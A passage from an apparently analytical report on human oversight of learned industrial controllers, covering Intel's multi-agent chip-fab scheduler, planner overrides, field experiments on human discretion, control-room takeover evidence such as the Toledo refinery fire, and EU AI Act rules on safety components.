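A product is urgent if its waiting lots need more machine time than remains on the machines already set up for it. Its urgency score is the number of hours its waiting lots need, plus a large constant if no machine is set up for it. Suppose product A needs 50 hours and its machines have 30 left, while product B needs 5 hours but has no machine set up for it. With a constant of 1,000, A scores 50 and B scores 1,005. Under the rules, B is selected, because the operation couldn't process it without a conversion.

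Jang and colleagues present these rules as protection against catastrophic losses of capacity, but the rules cover only one kind of mistake, a request for a product with no lots waiting. If one lot of A and fifty lots of B are waiting and the follower requests A, the machine still converts to A. The rules also don't intervene when a follower fails to request a conversion the factory badly needs.

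### What the simulations showed

The team built two simulators from Intel's production data. One covered a week in a factory with 159 machines, 26 operations and 35 product types, and the other three weeks with 115 machines, 21 operations and 20 product types. Both included planned maintenance and random breakdowns. The team compared its scheduler with two learned schedulers from earlier research, which it adapted to the factory. Those schedulers also had one agent per operation, but each agent could only choose among three handwritten dispatching rules.

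The new scheduler helped most when demand was high. At low demand, all three schedulers completed nearly the same share of the required lots. At the highest demand, about five times as much, the rivals' completion rates were 35% and 28% lower than the new scheduler's in the three-week simulation, and 9% and 6% lower in the one-week simulation. Jang and colleagues could not publish absolute figures because of Intel's confidentiality policy, so readers can't tell whether the best scheduler completed 95% of the lots on time or only half. The tests also didn't compare the new scheduler with Intel's planners or its existing scheduling method, and a factory would need that comparison before replacing either.

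Another test added the parts of the scheduler step by step. The table compares the results with those of followers that share a single reward and have no leader.

| Version | Total lateness | Completion rate | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with leader | 20% higher | 8% higher | 11% lower |
| Separate rewards, no leader | 25% lower | 14% higher | About the same |
| Separate rewards, with leader | 7% higher | 7% higher | 11% lower |
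| Separate rewards, with leader and handwritten rules | 84% lower | 33% higher | 3.7 times as high |

Most of the improvement came with the handwritten rules. Jang and colleagues conclude that the leader contributed too, but once the followers had separate rewards, adding a leader made lateness and completion worse. Results varied a lot between runs, and the team did not test the rules without a leader, so a simpler scheduler with only followers and rules might do just as well.

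Conversions became much more frequent with the rules, probably because the rules can turn a request for a product with no waiting lots into a conversion to an urgent product. Without them, such a request has no effect. Many of the scheduling decisions may therefore come from the rules rather than the agents. A count of how often the rules replaced a follower's choice would have shown how much of the schedule came from what the agents had learned.

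### Where planners fit in

Planners have no role in the method. People specify the demand for each shift, and engineers have to retrain the agents whenever the factory's machines, operations or products change. Training takes less than six hours on a server without a graphics processor, but Jang and colleagues expect the repeated manual work to be a problem, which they leave to future research.

Intel does not appear to have announced that it uses the scheduler in production. Yeganeh and colleagues later used one central policy to run a simulated chip factory, which avoided the need for coordination between agents. In a related project with General Motors, researchers at the University of Virginia trained agents that coordinate the settings of individual processes with the flow of work through the whole production system. Chen Li, one of the researchers, says the system can adapt to machine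 breakdowns "without human intervention". That would be useful on a night shift with no planner, but on other shifts a planner will sometimes want to intervene, and agents that have trained only with each other may respond badly.

### How one override affects another agent

Suppose a press makes small and large housings, and an assembly station fits them with electronics. A separate learned agent controls each machine. During training, the agents settled on a convention of running small housings in the first half of each hour and large ones in the second. No engineer wrote this convention down, but it lets the assembly station have the right tools ready. The line produces 10 jobs an hour when the two machines' schedules match and 4 when they don't.

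A planner now takes over the press to deal with some late orders. (Assume that the planner's commands always take effect, so that the override propensity is 1.) The planner doesn't know about the convention but happens to keep to it 70% of the time. The assembly agent carries on as before, so the average output is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 jobs an hour

The planner may have good reasons for the new sequence. Even if the planner's choices are worth 1 extra job an hour, the total is only 9.2, which is less than the 10 the agents produced on their own. If the assembly agent knew the planner's choices in time to prepare for them, the machines would always match and the total would be

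10 + 1 = 11 jobs an hour

The same override therefore raises the line's output by 1 job an hour if the other agent receives information about it, and lowers output by 0.8 jobs an hour if not. Without that information, the planner's choices would have to add more than 1.8 jobs an hour for the override to raise output. If they added 1 job an hour, the planner would have to keep to the convention more than 83% of the time.

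The communication doesn't have to be perfect. If the assembly agent gets the information in time in a share m of the otherwise mismatched cases, the total is 9.2 + 1.8m, which exceeds 10 once m is above 44%. However, the agent must have learned to use the information, because connecting a new signal to a finished policy achieves nothing. Training therefore has to include periods in which a simulated planner controls the press and the assembly agent receives the planned sequence. Here a person is the source of non-stationarity, and training can prepare the agents for it.

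The planner chose well, but the line lost output because the other agent wasn't informed. The loss is easy to misjudge afterwards because a report on the press alone might show that the planner's choices were better than the agent's, while a report on the whole line would show lower output and make the planner look incompetent.

Intel's scheduler has no channel for such information. If a planner converted a machine in the middle of a shift, the followers at later operations would detect the change only when different lots began to arrive. The leader would not send new goals until the next shift, up to 12 hours later. An override can also restrict the agent that the planner replaced. If a machine may spend 3 hours per shift on conversions and the planner uses 2 of them, the follower can't make a 90-minute conversion when it regains control later in the shift.

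### Choosing how much to take over

Planners can override a single agent, take over several connected agents, change the objectives of all the agents, or switch off learned scheduling altogether.

| What the planner takes over | Main advantage | Main drawback | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Little work, immediate effect | The other agents may not match | A short, urgent correction |
| A connected group | The planner controls both sides of a convention | More work, and mismatches at the edge of the group | A disruption in one area |
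| The shared goal | The agents stay coordinated | Too slow or too general for some requests | A change in priorities |
| The whole system | No agent acts on an outdated convention | People or simple rules have to schedule everything | Wrong data or a software fault |

In the example, taking over both the press and the assembly station would also produce 11 jobs an hour if the planner coordinated them as well as the agents did. The edge of a group should be where plenty of work is waiting between machines, because a stock of both sizes of housing would let the next station continue for a while despite a mismatch. Groups could often be fairly small, because each operation in Intel's one-week simulation leads directly to only 1.33 others on average.

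As at Fadhili, the factory would need to test every combination of agents that planners may switch off. With 26 followers, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations. It would be more practical to define perhaps a dozen groups of agents, test each in the simulator, and let planners take over only those groups.

Changing the shared goal is more promising than the table may suggest. Planners can't interpret the leader's three numbers, so demand would be a better input for them to change. Jang and colleagues trained the agents on randomly varying demand, which prepares the followers for a planner's request for more of one product. Simulating three weeks of scheduling takes less than three minutes, so the planner could compare the results with and without the change before the shift begins.

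Raising demand wouldn't move one customer's lot ahead of another's if both are the same product, because the scheduler processes those lots in order of arrival. The planner still needs to override a single decision to do that. Planners could reasonably adjust demand when a change can wait until the next shift and use single overrides otherwise, with an automatic message to the agents at neighbouring operations.

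### Field experiments on overrides

The example assumes that the planner's choices are better than the agent's, which may not be true. The best evidence comes from retail and warehousing companies that randomly varied how they used their employees' decisions or the software's instructions. Their software was not a group of learned scheduling agents, but their employees faced a similar choice between following a recommendation and using their own judgement.

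*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing poorly selling products from particular stores. The company's buyers could keep a product anyway, and they rejected more than half of the recommendations. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others (George Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, 2021). The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

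Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The software had little sales history for these products, while the buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers how well a part was selling to car dealers. Most of the retailer's products were older, and overriding the software on those lowered profitability. If the company had allowed overrides only for new products, it could have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the damage.

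The method is especially useful because the retailer recorded the buyers' overrides even where it ignored them, so it could compare the results of following and ignoring overrides. A factory that records only the overrides it carries out cannot make this comparison.

In a later experiment, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), a chain of spare-parts shops let its buyers adjust the sales forecasts that went into an inventory program, rather than the program's decisions. Profitability rose by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. Better forecasts didn't necessarily bring higher profits, so a factory that tried this should measure output or lateness as well as the accuracy of planners' estimates.

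The two results and the argument for letting planners change demand fit the idea that people should change inputs and leave outputs alone. However, the first experiment was about removing products and the second about managing stock, so the kind of decision may explain part of the difference in results. The scheduler also needs an input for what the person knows, such as an expected repair time.

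Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. Software told workers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had found a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were too difficult to follow exactly. According to a presentation by Imdahl, about three quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took 50% longer. Some of the extra time may be because awkward items take longer to pack in any box.

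Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. For the packages the program singled out, the share that workers moved to a larger box than the software prescribed fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

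This experiment shows that software works better when its designers expect people to depart from its instructions. It does not show whether the workers' changes were good or bad on average, because the company never randomly blocked them. On the line with the press, engineers could likewise train the assembly agent to predict when a planner would break the convention, so that it could prepare the right tools even if no message arrived.

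Other evidence from retail suggests when overrides are likely to go wrong. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* analysed data from a large retailer and found that managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain. They made forecasts worse when other people put pressure on them or when their incentives conflicted with the company's. A planner who moves an order forward because a sales manager has called three times may be making the schedule worse in the same way, although the sales manager may have information that the scheduler lacks.

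### Running such an experiment in a factory

No published experiment appears to have tested planners' overrides of a learned scheduler in a working factory in this way. The retailer's design would be hard to copy in a factory because an override at the press affects the assembly station within minutes, whereas keeping a part on the shelf in one store hardly affects sales in another. If a factory randomly followed some overrides and ignored others in the same shift, the mismatch caused by one override would also reduce the output of jobs in the comparison group.

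Randomising whole shifts would be better. In some shifts, the factory would carry out the planner's overrides. In the others, it would record them but follow the agents' decisions unless safety or a firm promise to a customer was involved. It would then compare the entire line's output and lateness between the two groups of shifts. Work left over from one shift would still affect the next, so the analysis should adjust for the queues at the start of each shift or, as in the cooling-plant test, leave out the first hours.

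To test the value of communication, the factory could carry out the overrides in a third group of shifts and also inform the other agents. In the example, the three kinds of shift would produce 10, 9.2 and 11 jobs an hour. A factory that tested only the first two would wrongly conclude that it should stop its planners from intervening.

### What people approve at Erlangen

In October 2026, Siemens presented a production-planning system, developed with the chip company Nvidia, at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. The factory has about 1,000 employees and makes electronics for industrial drives. The system's planning agents use a language model and simulations. Neither company describes them as reinforcement learning controllers, so the factory is evidence of how people and software divide authority, but not of how well learned scheduling works.

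When a new order arrives, the software generates several production plans and shows planners how each would affect the factory's performance measures. A digital twin of the whole factory tests the plans before anyone uses them. A person makes the final decision in dialogue with the agents, according to a news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*. Levi (2026) likewise reports that a fully autonomous factory is still a goal, in *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision remains with a person").

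The plans had sounded more ambitious in January, when Digital Watch's *NVIDIA and Siemens build new industrial AI operating system* reported that the companies wanted to test improvements virtually and turn the successful ones directly into operational changes. They may always have intended a person to approve the changes, but the October accounts make that step explicit.

Siemens has not published how many plans the software offers, how often planners reject all of them, or whether planners can add their own. If they cannot, their right of approval is much weaker, because the software alone decides what the options are. For example, if every plan moved a broken machine's jobs elsewhere, the planner could not choose to wait for the repair.

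The savings are also company claims. Siemens says that the planning system "can enable" cost savings of up to 20%, without giving a baseline, a measurement period or an average. Nvidia repeats the figure but adds no evidence. Siemens also claims reductions of up to 85% in engineering effort and up to 40% in time to market, but both figures refer to preparing production of new circuit boards. None of these figures measures whether planners make better decisions with the software than without it, or whether the plans they approve are better than the software's first choice.

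### Authority as a setting

NVIDIA sells the underlying design to other manufacturers as the Factory Operations Blueprint. It introduced the blueprint in 2026 as a way to build "an autonomous factory manager agent". In a more technical account from November, NVIDIA (2026) explains that developers choose which decisions need an operator's review. The same software can therefore be nearly autonomous in one factory and purely advisory in another.

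Its main example is a line that assembles circuit boards. After an inspection machine reports a possible defect, one agent inspects the board again, another sends a robot to take it to a repair station, and a third looks for the cause. The software then reports the evidence and recommends a correction. Nvidia demonstrated the robot transport with its simulation software, so the example is not a result from a working factory.

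At the electronics manufacturer Pegatron, people do more of the work. An agent watches the assembly process and alerts workers to mistakes, such as a forgotten screw. The workers correct the mistakes themselves and can ask the agent for more information. NVIDIA reports 7% lower labour costs per assembly line and 67% fewer defects at Pegatron, but again doesn't give the details needed to check how much of this came from the agent.

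| Use | What the software proposes | What it does itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning at Erlangen | Several plans and their expected effects | Runs simulations and tests the plans | Make the final decision |
| Nvidia's circuit-board example | A probable cause and a correction | Inspects the board again and sends a robot to move it | Review the decisions that developers have selected |
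| Assembly at Pegatron | Possible mistakes that need attention | Monitors the work and alerts workers | Correct the mistake |

In all three cases, the software gathers information on its own, while people make the more consequential decisions or do the physical correction. This division makes sense for production planning, where there is usually time to consider a proposal. But leaving the boundary to developers is risky, because a developer may classify moving a board as harmless when a shift supervisor knows that the repair station is full and another board will block the aisle. Planners and operators should help choose which decisions need review, and the factory should record every change to that list.

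It is hard to say how common such systems are. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide*, reports that the electronics maker Foxconn has achieved initial results with AI in production scheduling, among other uses. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, cites a systematic survey of industrial agents built on large general-purpose models. In the survey, 75% of the systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration in a realistic environment, and only 9.1% had evidence oriented towards deployment. Micron's dispatching agents already run autonomously, but their task is much narrower than planning a whole factory.

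## Whether operators can take over in time: control-room evidence

The right to override a controller is useful only if the operator can still run the process. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators may lose that ability. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, including the rare and difficult cases. Those cases require manual skill, an understanding of how the process reacts, and up-to-date knowledge of its condition. Operators acquire all three by running the process, but automation takes that work away from them.

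Experienced operators bring a process to a new operating level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has only watched an automated process for a long time may perform like a beginner when they take over. If the temperature then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or their own correction is causing it. The process is also likely to be harder to control than usual, because something has probably gone wrong.

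Operators need time to build up knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a learned controller when an alarm sounds does not have that time.

These problems may stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand before, as at Yokkaichi. Bainbridge draws on earlier studies and examples rather than her own experiment, and gives no figure for how quickly skills fade.

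### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

A takeover has four steps, and each takes time. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to notice a problem, four to understand it, one to decide what to do and three to do it. The takeover then lasts ten minutes, as assumed in the tank example. A better alarm might save most of the two minutes spent noticing the problem, but the other three steps would still take eight minutes.

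People are poor at noticing rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but a good controller can keep a fault from triggering it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve further and the temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then has to take over with no cooling capacity left. An alarm on unusual valve positions would give more warning than one on temperature alone.

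Understanding depends on knowledge of the process that supervisors tend to lack. Mode confusion makes this step even harder, because the operator must first work out who or what has been controlling the process.

People may rely too much on a controller that has nearly always been right. They have little chance of checking its decisions, because it may consider more measurements than they can and decide faster. Bainbridge therefore thinks operators can judge only whether a computer's decisions seem acceptable, and doubts they can do even that if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

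Acting requires manual skill that may have faded. An operator who is unsure how a valve affects the process has to adjust it slightly, wait for the result and adjust it again, which is slow when the process takes minutes to respond.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). Three of its four researchers later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, as a taller tree falls further.

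The experiments measured such different things that the researchers could not average the results directly. So they ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and calculated how well this ranking matched the ranking of the results. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the results are always higher with more automation, −1 if they are always lower, and 0 if there is no relationship.

| What the experiments measured | Average τ |
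|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload while the automation works | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant at a lenient threshold that allows a 10% chance of a false positive, but the fourth was not. Individual experiments varied widely. One had a τ of 1 for routine work and −1 after a failure, and another had 0 for both. Since τ uses only rankings, it shows the direction of automation's effect but not its size in minutes or errors.

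The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. A learned controller that sets a valve clearly chooses actions, and so does software that only recommends a setting.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They found no trade-off between how much automation helps in normal operation and how well operators perform when it fails. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, because automation must clearly help in normal operation before an experiment can show whether that help leads to worse performance when it fails.

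Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that results from simple tasks can predict what happens in a complex plant, which they regard as different in kind, not just larger. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, give them some support from railway signalling. Signallers' workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and their performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. This support is limited because a disrupted timetable differs from a failure of the automation itself.

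The 18 experiments give a plant good reason to check for this effect, but they are a poor basis for predicting its size. In a simulator, the plant could switch off the learned controller without warning and compare operators who normally supervise it with others who run the process by hand.

### Taking over a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, measured how people respond when ordinary automatic control fails. Their 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Each participant faced three faults:

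- *Nitrogen control.* The automatic control that keeps up the pressure in the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- *Nitrogen supply.* The main supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile reduce the pump power so that the pressure doesn't fall too far.
- *Reactor cooling.* Nobody can repair this fault from the control room. The participant has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague repairs the cooling system on site. This fault also sets off a flood of alarms.

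There were four groups of 23. The first had no special support. The second had alarm rationalisation, which filters out less important alarms so that people can concentrate on the critical ones. The third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had both of these and advice from an AI system.

The table compares average times, measured from the start of the fault, in the two groups that differed only in the AI advice. Standard deviations are in brackets. The main correction was the final adjustment of the nitrogen flow for the first fault and the switch to the backup for the second.

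| Fault | Switch to manual, no advice | Switch to manual, with advice | Main correction, no advice | Main correction, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | 276 s (46) | 107 s (131) | 339 s (150) | 259 s (170) |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s (80) | 63 s (84) | 361 s (103) | 155 s (169) |
| Reactor cooling | 190 s (117) | 117 s (56) | Not comparable | Not comparable |

Without advice, participants needed on average over four minutes to switch to manual after a nitrogen fault and about six to make the main correction. A slow operator, taken roughly as two standard deviations above the average, would need 639 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes, to correct the nitrogen flow. The ten minutes in the tank example is therefore not especially cautious.

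The advice shortened the average response time more than it shortened the slow responses. For the switch to manual after the nitrogen control fault, the average fell by nearly three minutes, but the time two standard deviations above the average was about six minutes in both groups. Evidently some participants acted on the advice almost at once, while others hardly benefited. The times probably don't follow a normal distribution, so this calculation is approximate, but a plant that wants to call its operators later because they have AI advice should first look at the slowest responses.

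Real operators would know the plant better than these students. But they would probably be less alert, because the students knew they were in a test and each run lasted only 15 to 18 minutes. The experiment did not test skill loss, because the participants had no long experience of manual control.

### Which kinds of support helped

Amazu and colleagues analysed the results of 87 participants, comparing each group with the one that had one less kind of support.

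| Support added | Nitrogen faults | Reactor cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rationalisation | Fewer alarms in one of the two, no change in failures | Fewer failures |
| Procedures on screen | Faster correction in one, mixed performance in the other | No change in failures |
| AI advice | Faster reactions, better overall performance | No significant change in failures or reaction time |

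Alarm rationalisation was the only support that significantly reduced failures, but only in the alarm flood, where people needed it most. The group with this support also had longer response times. Longer is better in this scenario, because Amazu and colleagues define response time here as how long the participant kept the reactor under control, although they treat the longer times as a drawback.

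By the same definition, the AI advice may have done some harm in the alarm flood. Participants kept the reactor under control for an average of 680 seconds with advice and 788 seconds without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that advice helps most when the situation is worst.

The evidence for on-screen procedures is weak. Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between the two groups and found three significant differences, when chance alone would produce one or two. They also report in one place that the group with on-screen procedures had more alarms and in another that it had fewer, but the difference was not significant.

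### Advice from a reinforcement learning agent

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the advice comes from a probabilistic model based on the plant's physics. The model checks for contradictions, such as a nitrogen flow that is too low while the control is on automatic. It infers the likely fault, often before the first alarm, and selects the steps the operator should take.

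Some steps require an exact setting, which a reinforcement learning agent supplies. Its training reward is

r = −Σᵢ |yᵢ − yᵢ*|

where yᵢ is a measurement and yᵢ* its target, so the agent does best by keeping every measurement close to its target. For the nitrogen control fault, the probabilistic model recommended a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour and the agent suggested 5.6. If the agent had suggested 8, the screen would have shown only the range. The participant decided whether to follow the advice and entered the setting by hand, so the learned policy never had authority over the plant.

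Abbas and colleagues compared 23 people who did not get the advice with 25 who did, although they give the total as 47. The participants seem to be largely the same people as in two of Amazu and colleagues' groups, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The paper's abstract reports that the advice increased awareness of the situation, but its results and discussion report that the advice decreased it. Overall performance was better without the advice according to the results, but better with it according to the discussion. The conflict over awareness may come partly from the use of two questionnaires. Participants' ratings of their own awareness after each run did not differ significantly between the groups, but the group with advice scored significantly lower on questions about the plant asked during the run. Participants with advice may therefore have been less aware of the plant's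 condition without realising it.

That would fit the lumberjack effect, but the advice never failed partway through the experiment, so it is unknown whether lower awareness would have slowed recovery. Eye tracking showed that people with advice looked more at the suggestions than at the full procedures, which saved time but probably taught them less about the plant.

Among participants who received the agent's advice, those who followed its settings most closely also scored higher on awareness and recovered faster. This could mean that following the advice helped, or that more capable participants both followed it more closely and performed better.

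*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), the latest analysis of this simulator experiment, compared physical signs of strain in 20 people without advice and 21 with it. Pupils were significantly smaller with advice, about 3.3 millimetres across compared with 3.5 to 3.6 without it. Heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance did not differ significantly. The researchers take smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental effort. Lower effort is welcome if the advice removes needless work, but less so if people have stopped thinking about the process.

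People who followed the computer's advice reacted faster in this experiment, although Bainbridge had predicted that they would react more slowly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves. The likely reason is that the students had to search a procedure for each fault, whereas Bainbridge was thinking of operators who already knew what to do. The experiment did not test her other concern, that following advice gives people no practice in thinking for themselves.

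The most direct evidence would come from letting a learned controller run a simulated plant for hours or days, making it fail, and timing the operators' recovery. No such experiment appears to have been published.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two BP employees and caused about $597 million in property damage, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024). No learned controller was involved, but people had to take control of a disturbed process under conditions that a failing learned controller could also create.

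The trouble began the day before, when water built up in a drum in one of the refinery's crude oil units and liquid overflowed into other equipment, according to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*. The refinery then had to send naphtha, a light and highly flammable petroleum liquid, elsewhere. *BP's Toledo refinery hit by multiple problems, leak before fire, agency finds* (Shivaprasad, Patel and Verma, 2023) reports that most units kept running while staff evaluated a repair plan for part of the plant.

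On the day of the fire, there was a disturbance in the unit that treats naphtha with hydrogen. According to AIHA's *CSB* (2024), the control-room operators' decisions in response caused liquid naphtha to overfill a drum that normally held only vapour. The last 37 minutes went as follows:

- **6:09 p.m.** Naphtha begins to fill the drum. It overflows through vapour pipes to boilers and furnaces, several of which give off visible smoke, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023) describes.
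- **6:32 p.m.** Workers start draining naphtha from the drum onto the ground, where it forms a vapour cloud.
- **6:46 p.m.** The cloud reaches an ignition source and catches fire.

The workers had more than three times the ten minutes available in the tank example, and they noticed that something was wrong and acted on it. They struggled to understand the situation and choose a safe response. Draining an overfull drum makes sense if the liquid is the only danger, but here it released a flammable cloud.

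The alarms made this harder. The Chemical Engineer reports that there were 3,712, and Chemistry World reports that they came in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of one every 12 seconds. Reading each alarm for only five seconds would have taken one person more than five hours. The Chemical Safety Board found that the flood of alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators and delayed their response to critical ones.

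The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), lists alarm flood as one of four safety issues, along with preventing liquid overflow, managing abnormal situations and learning from incidents. Chemistry World reports that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not developed new safeguards to prevent another. Shivaprasad and colleagues add that US investigators had earlier found that the company did not properly train workers at the refinery.

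The fire therefore cannot be blamed on the operators' decisions alone, and fewer alarms might not have prevented it. A device that reliably stopped liquid from entering the drum would have protected the workers even if they had misread the situation.

A similar handover could happen in a plant with several learned controllers. One disturbance might push them all outside their limits within minutes, so that each falls back and raises its own alarm just as the process alarms start. The plant could combine the controllers' alarms into one that lists the loops now under manual control and the disturbance that probably caused the fallback.

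### Testing the remedies

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If each of five crews at a plant like Yokkaichi ran the column manually for one eight-hour shift a month, the column would be under manual control for 40 of about 730 hours, or 5.5% of the time. With steam use 40% lower under learned control, this would lower the overall saving to about 38%, which seems a modest reduction.

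No controlled trial appears to have tested how much manual practice preserves an operator's skill. Practice on quiet days leaves out the disturbances in which an operator is most likely to have to take over. Practice during a disturbance would be better training but could endanger the plant.

Simulators avoid that danger. Bainbridge argues that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, she recommends also teaching general problem-solving strategies. As with manual practice, the support for this training comes more from good reasoning than from trials in which operators took over from automation.

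Plants that train controllers by reinforcement learning often already have a simulator. They could save the situations in which the policy performed badly and have operators practice taking over from there in the simulator. This would be more useful than rehearsing only the faults in the manual, because it trains operators for the cases in which they are most likely to have to take over.

There is more direct evidence for earlier warnings. In the formaldehyde plant, advice that often came before the first alarm led to faster reactions to the nitrogen faults. Abbas and colleagues also cite an experiment with 32 graduate students in which software for identifying the right emergency procedure at a nuclear plant reduced errors and decision time by 25%. But early advice did not significantly reduce failures in the alarm flood, and students may benefit more from it than experienced operators.

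Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict when a person would fail. Their model uses process measurements, alarms and the participant's actions, and identified failures in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. They don't report testing it on people whose data it had not already used, or how many minutes' warning it gave. If it works for new people, a plant could use it to call a second operator. Using it to return authority to the learned controller would be riskier, because the person may be struggling with the same fault that the controller could not handle.

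Both the experiment and the accident suggest that fewer alarms help operators. Filtering helped students in the simulated flood, and thousands of alarms hampered operators at Toledo. A plant still has to choose carefully which alarms to remove, since one that is a nuisance on most days may be the only early sign of a rare fault.

Evidence is mixed on whether showing operators what the controller is doing helps them. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays helped people work with automation of individual components. Its third experiment did not confirm the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures. A display is therefore more likely to help with one learned valve controller than with a group of agents that reschedule a factory.

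Such a display could show the policy's predicted moves for the next 15 minutes and how close the process is to the point where the backup takes over. But Bainbridge warns that checking a computer can add to the work. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer.

### What people can do that automation can't

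*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's variable behaviour is an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual safety solutions would work, and objects to treating it mainly as a source of error that designers should eliminate or control. For example, Bainbridge points out that procedures can't cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps.

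The reactor cooling fault in the formaldehyde plant shows why people are hard to replace. Operators couldn't repair it from the control room, so somebody had to go to the equipment. In Google's commercial cooling plants, people also found sensor faults that the software's checks had missed. A learned policy can't inspect equipment or call the maintenance crew, and it may have no action for a situation that its training didn't include.

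Accident reports also give a biased picture of human performance. If operators recover from 99 disturbances and fail to recover from one, only the failure is likely to lead to a public investigation. Plants could correct this by recording successful recoveries as well as failures, including what the operator noticed and how long the takeover took. These records would also give plants response times from their own experienced staff instead of from students.

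Bainbridge agrees that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. An operator who has an hour to diagnose a blocked pipe can check the drawings and send someone to look at it. This favours a fallback that stabilises the process first, so that the operator has time to find the cause. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concludes that the plant should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

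## Legal and technical rules on human control of industrial AI

A legal right to intervene does not guarantee the time, knowledge or skill needed to take over a process. Rules on industrial AI can require that a person is able to intervene, that the person is competent to do so, or that the intervention succeeds. The main texts mostly cover the ability to intervene, and some also cover competence. None requires proof that a person would act in time.

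Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a packing line where workers clear jams by hand at one station. In one design, the controller adjusts the speed only to raise output. A separate safety system, which the controller can't change, caps the speed and stops the line whenever someone opens a guard. In another design, the manufacturer leaves out the guard, and the controller has to stop the rollers when a camera shows a hand near them. Different rules apply to the second design because the learned controller performs a safety function.

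### When the controller is high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. AI built into a product such as a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that meets either of these conditions:

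- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

According to a recital, optimising performance or automating a task is not in itself a safety function, so the controller that only raises output doesn't meet the first condition. It shouldn't meet the second either, because if a fault makes it request the highest possible speed, the cap still holds and the guard still stops the line. Without that separate protection, the controller could meet the second condition even though it is only an optimiser. The definition also mentions property, so the separate system should prevent serious damage to equipment as well as injuries.

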